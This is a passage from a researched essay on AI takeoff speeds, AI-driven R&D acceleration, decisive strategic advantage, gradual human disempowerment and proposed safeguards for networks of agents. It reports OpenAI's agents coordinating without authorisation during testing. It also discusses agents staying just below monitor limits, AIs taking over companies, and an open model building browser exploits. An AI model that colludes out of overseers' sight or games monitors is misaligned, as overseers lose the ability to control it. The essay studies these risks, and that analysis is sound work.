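| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 15 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 27 |

The rise in late 2024 is the closest thing to a discontinuity. At 8 points a year, the record would have risen about 4 points in those six months, but it rose nearly 13. In Grace's units, the excess equals a little over a year of progress at the earlier rate. But the record had risen only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate the excess equals nearly four years. Early scores are uncertain by several points, so both figures are approximate, but both are far below the ten or twenty years that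 would count as strong evidence of a jump.

Progress in the five months to November 2026 was about as fast as in late 2024. If the record score had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5 onwards, it would have been about 168 when Fable 5.2 came out, so the new model was roughly half a year ahead of that trend. But Bogaart and colleagues call its score "just one data point", and Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which shifted strong models' scores by about a point on average. Progress also slowed after late 2024, which is a reason not to extrapolate very far from the latest fast period.

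### The time horizon

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measured a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and, in the spring of 2026, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

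A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace someone for two working days. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. To address this, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In the original series, the horizon had doubled about every four months.

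Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI finds that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October of that year, close to when the first reasoning models appeared. But the index rises by a similar number of points each year, while the horizon multiplies. Nobody knows which scale better reflects what people care about, so "smooth" is a safer description of progress than "linear" or "exponential".

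### Tests that go from zero to solved

Progress on individual tests often looks much more dramatic. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, the best score under comparable conditions rose from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September.

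Progress like this doesn't require a sudden change in ability. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that depends on the gap between the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 5% when the model is three units short, and 95% when it is three units ahead. If ability rises by one unit every month, the score on a test where every problem has the same difficulty goes from 5% to 95% in six months. If the problems are instead spread evenly over twenty units of difficulty, the score goes from about 35% to about 65% in the same six months.

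New benchmarks tend to resemble the first kind of test, because their designers want problems that current models fail. A test that models already half solve attracts little attention, so researchers notice a test when scores are near zero and watch it while scores rise fastest.

Researchers argued about a similar effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, dangerous abilities might also appear that way.

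Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer earns credit, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 98% it scores 90%. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection appeared under just two scoring rules, both harsh. Scoring ordinary image-recognition networks in the same way made them appear to gain abilities suddenly too.

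This explained most of the known cases but made them no less important, because someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right. A forecaster who tracks partial success may see a change coming that pass rates hide. OpenAI took up a measure of this kind in November 2026. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time and proposed the measure as a way to monitor the industry's pace. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token, or piece of text. A value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity has no pass mark, so it should show few artificial jumps, but it is hard to tell from a fall in perplexity what new things a model will be able to do.

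The most striking event was in mathematics. According to Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi also reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Because a conjecture is either proved or not, we can't tell from this result whether the ability behind it had grown steadily or all at once.

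The index has the opposite fault of hiding jumps, because it averages over many tests. If models suddenly gained a very important ability, such as choosing good research directions, but only two of several dozen benchmarks tested for it, the index might move by only a point or two.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

By the middle of 2026, leaders of the AI companies had begun to describe a feedback loop. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," in a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the phrase "the foothills of the singularity". In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI was doing more and more of the work on its own successors, and he urged AI companies to slow down. These people know more than outsiders about their own laboratories, but they were also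 using such claims to raise money. Axios pointed out that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The share is weak evidence of how fast the research is going. If Claude mostly leads tasks that weren't causing delays, the share could double without Anthropic finishing its next model any sooner.

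METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including test scores for unreleased models and records of computing use, and conducted about 15 interviews. Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

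METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply expanded its training computers faster than before. Staff said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with few from AI working alone.

This can be reconciled with Anthropic's own statements. In its public August report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its old level, and both Anthropic and METR would be right. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version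 of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it said that exceeding 2 overall was plausible.

METR listed several reasons why its figure might be too high. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is only catching up. The index also favours tasks whose results a program can check. METR also gave reasons why the figure might be too low. Some growth rates had increased again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

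The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgment, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to see it.

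### From twelvefold to twofold

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's progress had only doubled. One explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had argued in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

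The two figures could also both be right. Suppose staff could do 55% of the work twelve times as fast, and the remaining 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 45 + 55/12, or about 50. Even if the staff's 55% took no time at all, the project would still take 45 days. If this describes Anthropic, doubling its speed again would require speeding up the work that AI has not yet sped up.

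METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident in its assessment.

### Estimates of *r*

Whether feedback of this kind leads to runaway growth depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated *r* at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Their range allows for anything from growth that gradually slows to a quick runaway, and their middle estimate is only just above 1, the dividing line between the two.

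The range is wide because nobody has a good count of research effort. Epoch AI calculates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability, which is about 2.6 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative research effort quadrupled over the same year, *r* is about 1.3, and if it grew eightfold, *r* is about 0.9. Effort could mean the number of researchers, the hours they worked, or the computing power they used in experiments, and each choice gives a different answer. Estimates from past data are also a poor guide to how fast the easy ideas will run out.

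*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also published by Forethought, adds a variable that the simple equation leaves out, the time each AI system takes to help build a better one. If each generation takes six months and is ten times as capable as the last, five years produce ten generations and a ten-billion-fold increase in capability. Capability still remains finite at every date. If instead the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the generations fit into the first year, however many there are. Capability would then grow without limit within that year even if each generation added only the same fixed amount.

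Growth can become vertical only if the loop's duration shrinks towards zero, but training runs and experiments always take some time. According to the paper, faster-than-exponential growth would therefore probably end when developers can't shorten the loop any further. The paper also describes growth between exponential and vertical. If each AI researcher's contribution rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite.

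Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October, according to The Indian Express. If each model had done much to help build the next, the cycle of AI improving AI would already take only a month or two, but nothing public shows that they did. With modest gains per cycle, progress at that pace would still be smooth, but institutions would have very little time to respond.

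### Tests and ordinary work

Progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer, because companies can train a model on such tasks by rewarding each success, whereas judgment is harder to reward. As part of METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a similar test, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff, Mantell and Stewart report.

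Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks this gap undermines the most influential forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's tasks with data OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates of task length are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

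The second finding matters more than the first. If real work follows the same trend as the tests and is just 33 times behind, a doubling every four months puts it about twenty months behind. If real work is on a slower trend, it will fall further and further behind. Four months is a short period for judging which is true, and people may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which makes workplace data harder to interpret. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. Still, he is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what a model can do with untidy ones, and research on new AI systems includes many untidy tasks.

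### Where the progress happens

Few places can train the strongest models, according to Epoch's figures. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power in AI chips shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The total is growing quickly but not explosively. New capacity doubles about every nine months, which is slower than the roughly sixfold annual increase in 2023.

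No one company has pulled far ahead of the others. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook another Gemini model on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's earlier lead in reasoning models lasted half a year. It released the first ones in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had one that scored almost as well as OpenAI's o1 by January 2025, Anthropic had one in February, and Google set a new record with its own in March. Hanson expected this sort of leakage between competitors, and Yudkowsky did not.

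Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. Mantell and Stewart find that the best open models perform about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, scored 157 on Epoch's general index, a level that closed models had passed in March. These abilities reach the public quickly. In one Epoch experiment, the open model GLM 5.3 studied published security fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

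The gap in ability can grow even if the delay stays constant. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay is a gap of 7 points. If the leaders double their pace and the followers stay six months behind, the gap grows to 14 points. The public lag also leaves out the models that companies keep for themselves. Most people who download an open model can run or adapt it but can't train its successor, so open models spread the use of AI much more widely than its development.

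The share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and there could soon be enough hardware to run at most almost two billion agents if they used cheap models. Companies are adopting AI more slowly than individuals because they have to redesign how they work and decide when to trust the results.

Progress looks faster when measured by revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. It attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. If one firm earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1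 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, even though neither firm's growth has sped up.

### Signs in the economy

If AI were transforming production, the effect should eventually appear in economic statistics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 American indicators, some of them proposed by the economist William Nordhaus in 2021. In June 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". It rated seven indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct signs, were among the seven neutral indicators.

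The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. They went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have been rising for many years. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would probably have covered if its trend had stopped in 2010, so a series that kept rising can earn a strong rating even if its trend hasn't changed in the age of AI.

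None of these figures comes close to the four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. But output responds late to advances in AI, so the absence of an economic boom is evidence against the view that a transformation was already well under way by mid-2026, and much weaker evidence about what might happen in the following two years.

### Which takeoff this looks like

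The record favours a gradual takeoff. No release moved the general measures by more than a few years' worth of earlier progress, several companies stayed close together, and the largest improvement in method spread within months. Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that this kind of progress would count somewhat against his view.

People also disagree about whether the takeoff has begun, as Vinge said they would in a soft one. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had passed its mark for "dramatic acceleration". A few months after the event, people with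 the same documents could not settle whether a defined line had been crossed.

The length of the takeoff is much less certain than its shape. After METR's report, some forecasters expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine notes that most people who worry about AI risks still thought the extreme ones were a few years away. An explosion in 2027 would be a hard takeoff by any of the usual definitions, even if every trend leading up to it had been smooth.

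Several observations fit both a soft and a discrete takeoff. Gradualists would expect time horizons to double every few months, but this doubling is also consistent with a sudden jump that starts only once AI does most of the research. The same is true of the lack of dramatic change in the economy, and of a year in which AI helped researchers without replacing them. Even a doubled pace at Anthropic could be a single step up, like the one in 2024, or the early part of a runaway, since values of *r* just above and just below 1 look almost the same at first. The two kinds of takeoff would look different if AI led most of the research at one company. In a discrete takeoff, that company's models would then keep pulling further ahead of its rivals', while in a distributed one the rivals would catch up within months, as they did with reasoning models.

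There is little support so far for the network hypothesis's claim about where machine intelligence emerges. The gains came from training runs at a handful of companies, and the clearest acceleration was in models that only people inside one of those companies could use.

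## Whether a gradual and distributed takeoff is safer

Much of the appeal of a soft takeoff is that it sounds safer than a sudden one. If no system leaps ahead, people should have time to notice problems and fix them, provided they still have the power to act. No single system should be able to take over if many share the capability, but this helps only as long as the capability stays shared and the systems don't all drift in the same direction.

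### People inside the transition

In his 2005 talk, Vinge considered a ban on research futile and looked for ways to keep people involved instead. He favoured intelligence amplification, which means using technology to extend human thinking. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the Singularity. Amplification might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up with events and have some control over them. The Internet could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people watch what was happening and provide "safe counsel". Vinge thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, and that technology could draw on it a little at a time.

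Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry instincts from millions of years of violent evolution, which could be suicidal in beings with far more power. He suggested that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. He recommended more public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and wanted as many people as possible to benefit. That would make it harder for one amplified group to dominate the rest, but it would also give everybody more power to act on the same instincts. Gannis's alternative looks less safe now than it did in 2005, because companies train language models on human writing, which records those instincts in detail.

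A slow transition also lets people learn from small failures. When a security firm found Moltbook's database unprotected, the site cancelled every access key. Few owners had sent their agents there to do anything important, so the mistake did fairly little harm. The same mistake in a network that managed people's savings would have been much worse. But people can learn only from failures they notice, and in Anthropic's office market the owners of weaker agents got worse prices and were broadly content. Small failures may also teach people little about large ones, because a network of much stronger agents could behave differently from a network of weak ones.

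In the 2007 talk on the IEET website, Cascio worried that people would know machine minds had biases but be unable to see what they were. He therefore wanted an "Open Singularity". At minimum, a much wider range of people would help decide, from the beginning, what the technology was for. He preferred to go further and open the software and models to millions of collaborators, who could look for flaws. He admitted that accidents would happen and that a few people would try to do harm, but he thought secrecy carried the same risks and left fewer people able to respond. He cited digital security and the response to SARS as cases where openness had helped.

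Digital security supports his view less clearly now that an open model has turned published security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. A published fix protects people who install it quickly, but it also helps attackers target people who haven't. Openness also reveals less than it did when programmers wrote most software by hand. The billions of numbers in an open-weight model don't show its biases, so people still have to test for them.

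### How one actor might still pull ahead

Even if many projects advance together, one of them may become strong enough to dominate the rest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance of this at 30% or more. He assumed, as Christiano did, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast.

His argument begins with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. To make this more precise, he used chess's Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had that large an advantage over the whole world of 1910, though he noted that he was no historian.

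If a 30-year lead is decisive at the old pace of progress, a one-year lead is decisive when progress is 30 times as fast. Technology companies often have leads of about a year. Britain couldn't keep its early industrial methods secret for decades, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out, but an AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. An AI company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, for example, lost money for years while its parent company covered the losses.

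Kokotajlo also considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader. He thought pooling research would be harder than pooling trade, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If they succeeded, the coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

A few months later he found a serious mistake in this reasoning, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had assumed that a company with a one-year lead would still be a year ahead after progress sped up. That is true if each company relies on its own discoveries, like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Published research, however, is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows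 only slightly, and at motorway speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

The size of the effect can be calculated with Kokotajlo's model, in which a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose that the leader and its nearest rival each get a share *s* of their progress from discoveries they keep secret, and the rest from research that everyone can read. Suppose also that the leader starts one "old year" ahead, meaning the progress it makes in a year at its starting pace. If the leader's stock of ideas grows at a rate *k*, the gap between the two projects grows at only *sk*, because public research adds the same amount to both. By the time the leader's progress is 30 times as fast, the gap is 30^*s* old years.

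| Share of progress from secret discoveries | Lead in old years | Lead in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 1 year |
| 50% | 5.5 | 67 days |
| 30% | 2.8 | 34 days |
| 10% | 1.4 | 17 days |

The original argument depends on the first row. In the last row, which matches Kokotajlo's own example, the lead equals less than a year and a half of progress at the old rate, rather than 30 years.

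He concluded that his argument was wrong, and that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. He still thought one company might gain such an advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The table doesn't rule this out, because both projects in it have the same share of secret discoveries. A leader that did much more secret research than its rival would keep gaining ground.

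Kokotajlo was also more interested in small groups gaining control of large ones than in wars between a company and a country. A company with better technology might take over a government through lobbying and activism, and he usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company. He had come to be more concerned with "points of no return", after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, than with decisive advantage itself.

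His correction suggests a way to test whether public research drives most AI progress. If it does, the followers' delay should shrink as the pace rises. If the followers stay about six months behind while the leaders speed up, private discoveries must account for more of the progress. Anthropic's decision not to reveal what caused its acceleration is the kind of hoarding he described in 2019.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

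Humanity could lose control even if no project gained a decisive lead. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need human participation to function. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting or striking. They also have influence simply because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and deliberate efforts such as voting or striking become less effective.

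Labour receives about 60% of American output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. If machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply, she has less to spend and companies have less reason to make what she wants. A company that insists on human review of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Wages may rise for a while, as they do in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, and then collapse before AI has automated the last tasks. A country could therefore look prosperous for most of the time that its people were losing influence.

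Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. Once AI systems produce and pass on much of what people read, an idea can spread because machines reproduce it easily. A small example is "Sydney", the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

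Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse orders to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies to a country that depends on oil revenue, where rulers often have less reason to listen to the public. Norway is an exception that remained democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and still needs its citizens to run them.

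These changes can reinforce one another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that profit lobbying for more automation. People as a group could lose the ability to control the outcome even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

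The argument depends on AI eventually outcompeting people in almost every role, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that. The labour share of income is an obvious measure to track, but a fall would be hard to interpret because capital's share had been rising for many years before modern AI. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture it produces.

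### What a digital proxy could preserve

Digital proxies could make this problem better or worse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that "advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and keep up with the machines that would otherwise replace people. If laws become too long for anyone to read and markets too fast for anyone to follow, a good delegate could do both for its owner. This resembles Vinge's hope that technology would help people keep pace with events.

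The difficulty is getting digital proxies to represent people accurately. The digital twins in Peng's studies captured little of what distinguishes one person from another, and they viewed technology companies' practices more favorably than the people they represented did. A million such proxies would give those companies more influence while appearing to speak for the public. People with better agents would also get better deals, as they did in Anthropic's office market.

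Even a perfect delegate would preserve only part of a person's influence. It could vote, bargain or complain on her behalf, but it couldn't make an employer need her work. Train drivers have leverage because they can stop the trains by striking, and they would lose it if machines drove the trains, however well their delegates argued. Delegates would be most useful in institutions that already had to listen to people, such as courts and legislatures.

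People also give decisions away through proxies. An assistant that chooses someone's news, shopping and contacts may save her hours every week, and she may gradually stop noticing the choices it makes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself. It becomes harmful if, for example, it distorts the person's picture of reality or leads her to judgments that aren't really her own. Kulveit's scenario is more permanent, because people lose the options they would need to act on their values.

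### Replies to the disempowerment argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds scenarios of this kind unlikely because in them society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they contain only feedback that makes the problem worse. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which can slow or redirect a technology. He cites the historian Roland, who says technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

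Jedlička is right that Kulveit's paper contains little organised conflict, but it does discuss resistance, and argues that those who resist lose out to competitors. If one country refuses to automate its army while a hostile neighbour automates its own, the first country may not be able to keep refusing for long. Whether public anger could overcome that pressure probably depends on how early it comes, since strikes work best while employers still need workers.

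Jedlička's alternative doesn't make a gradual takeoff safe either. He expects a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause by believing a technological singularity is near. A bank can fail this way when customers who expect it to collapse all withdraw their money. By the same logic, AI could improve smoothly for years and still provoke a sudden political crisis.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying AI agents and assigning liability for them, is more reassuring. It proposes a legal arrangement called an A-corp and responds to the objection that this would hasten disempowerment. It argues that governments can tax AI activity and redistribute the money, and that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. This answers the concern about poverty well, but doesn't address Kulveit's main claim that votes count for less when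 the state doesn't need the voters.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the rules. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets software run its buses hasn't lost anything permanently if the council can replace the software next year. It is in a worse position if nobody at the council understands the system and the only company that could replace it uses the same model. A practical test is therefore whether an institution can still take back a decision, which some institutions can check by making the decision themselves for a week.

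### How a slow takeoff might end

Raymond Arnold (Raemon) thinks that many people who talk about a slow takeoff picture only its early part, while events still make sense to humans. They expect a balance of power and good defensive technology to keep something like a normal economy going. Arnold doubts this, but in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* he uses a novel by Charles Stross to explore where it would lead past that early part.

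In the novel *Accelerando*, machines displace people over decades, with no single day on which a machine seizes power. Each chapter moves forward about a decade. In the first, a man in smart glasses gives away business ideas. By the fourth, processors individually weaker than a human brain together do far more thinking than all of humanity. Later, self-aware corporations displace people as the dominant intelligence, and a new economic system develops that people can join only through surgery that leaves them no longer human. By the end, machine minds have taken apart most of the inner planets to build computers, and refugees live in the outer solar system.

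Arnold found this about as optimistic as such a story could plausibly be without a powerful friendly AI that could enforce permanent safeguards. He doubted that even the refugees would survive, because a single group that wanted all the available matter would threaten everyone else. A commenter who identified himself as Stross replied that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than Arnold thought. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the apparent survivors in the last chapter are simulations that an AI runs for its own purposes.

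The story is useful because it separates the speed of a process from where it ends. It isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and the commenter himself dismissed present AI as a hype bubble. But forty years of successful adjustment would be weak evidence that the fiftieth year will go well if the machines keep improving and nothing stops them from competing with people for resources. A takeoff can also be slow for most of its duration and then speed up, as in the earlier example with *r* = 2.

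### When there is no single system to test

A company can test a new model before releasing it and hold it back if the results are alarming. This works badly if the dangerous ability belongs to a group of models. Suppose a harmful task has four parts, and four models from different companies can each do a different one. Each model fails the complete task, so each company can truthfully report that its model is below the danger line. But a customer who connects the four with a coordinating program can do the whole task. The ability might also appear when somebody improves the coordinating program, with no new model to test.

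Gradual loss of control also has no single culprit or defining event, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Much of the work of managing it would therefore come after companies had released their systems, including making sure that people could still meet their economic needs. Tomašev and colleagues, who think that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, suggest tracking how a network's abilities grow over time as well as setting fixed thresholds. A trend is harder for regulators to act on than a threshold, though, because a gradual rise doesn't show them when to intervene.

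Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. The reasoning inside one large model is hard to read, but messages and payments between agents are visible from outside and can be recorded, taxed or blocked. This advantage applies only when agents use channels that someone is watching, and OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation in July 2026 even though they were being tested.

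### Safeguards for a network of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a plan with four layers: the design of a controlled market in which agents deal with one another, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and outside regulation. Most of the new ideas are in the market design.

Every agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would make harmful results traceable through a chain of agents. Before accepting a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent check found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents that broke trust would lose access to the market. Small taxes on messages would discourage spam, and harmful behaviour would incur larger fees. For instance, an agent whose additions to a shared database were 95% duplicates would pay much more than one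 that added something new.

Other rules would limit how agents interact. An agent that runs code could reach private data only through a monitored gateway. If transactions surged or one group seized too much computing power, automatic "circuit breakers" would raise costs, slow particular agents or pause nearly everything. Monitors would watch the whole network for signs of a patchwork AGI. They would keep some of their criteria secret, because an agent that knew a limit could stay just below it.

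Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Trials so far have been partial, and the results on Moltbook were not encouraging.

| Proposed safeguard | Closest trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity linked to an owner | Moltbook asked owners to verify their accounts | About 7% of registered agents had a verified owner in October 2026 |
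| Limits on activity | Moltbook's public limit allowed 48 posts a day | One account averaged 410 |
| Emergency stop | Moltbook cancelled every access key after its security breach | Activity stopped for 44 hours, and agents then returned |
| Insulated market | Microsoft built a marketplace with synthetic customers | Researchers could test manipulation without harming anyone |
| Protection from malicious instructions | Researchers built CaMeL, a system that controls where an agent's data can go | A tricked model still can't send data where the rules forbid it |

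Several layers of safeguards are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four, but if a shared weakness makes every layer miss the same actions, one in ten gets through. Independence is hard to achieve when the agents, the AI judges that settle disputes and the automated monitors might all run on the same few models.

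Human checks also become impractical as a network grows. If a million agents each made ten purchases a day and a person spent one minute checking each purchase, the work would take more than 20,000 people working eight-hour days. Because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may prefer one without them. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more if customers valued the certificates. They also warn that someone could capture the central infrastructure and turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

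### Who answers for an agent

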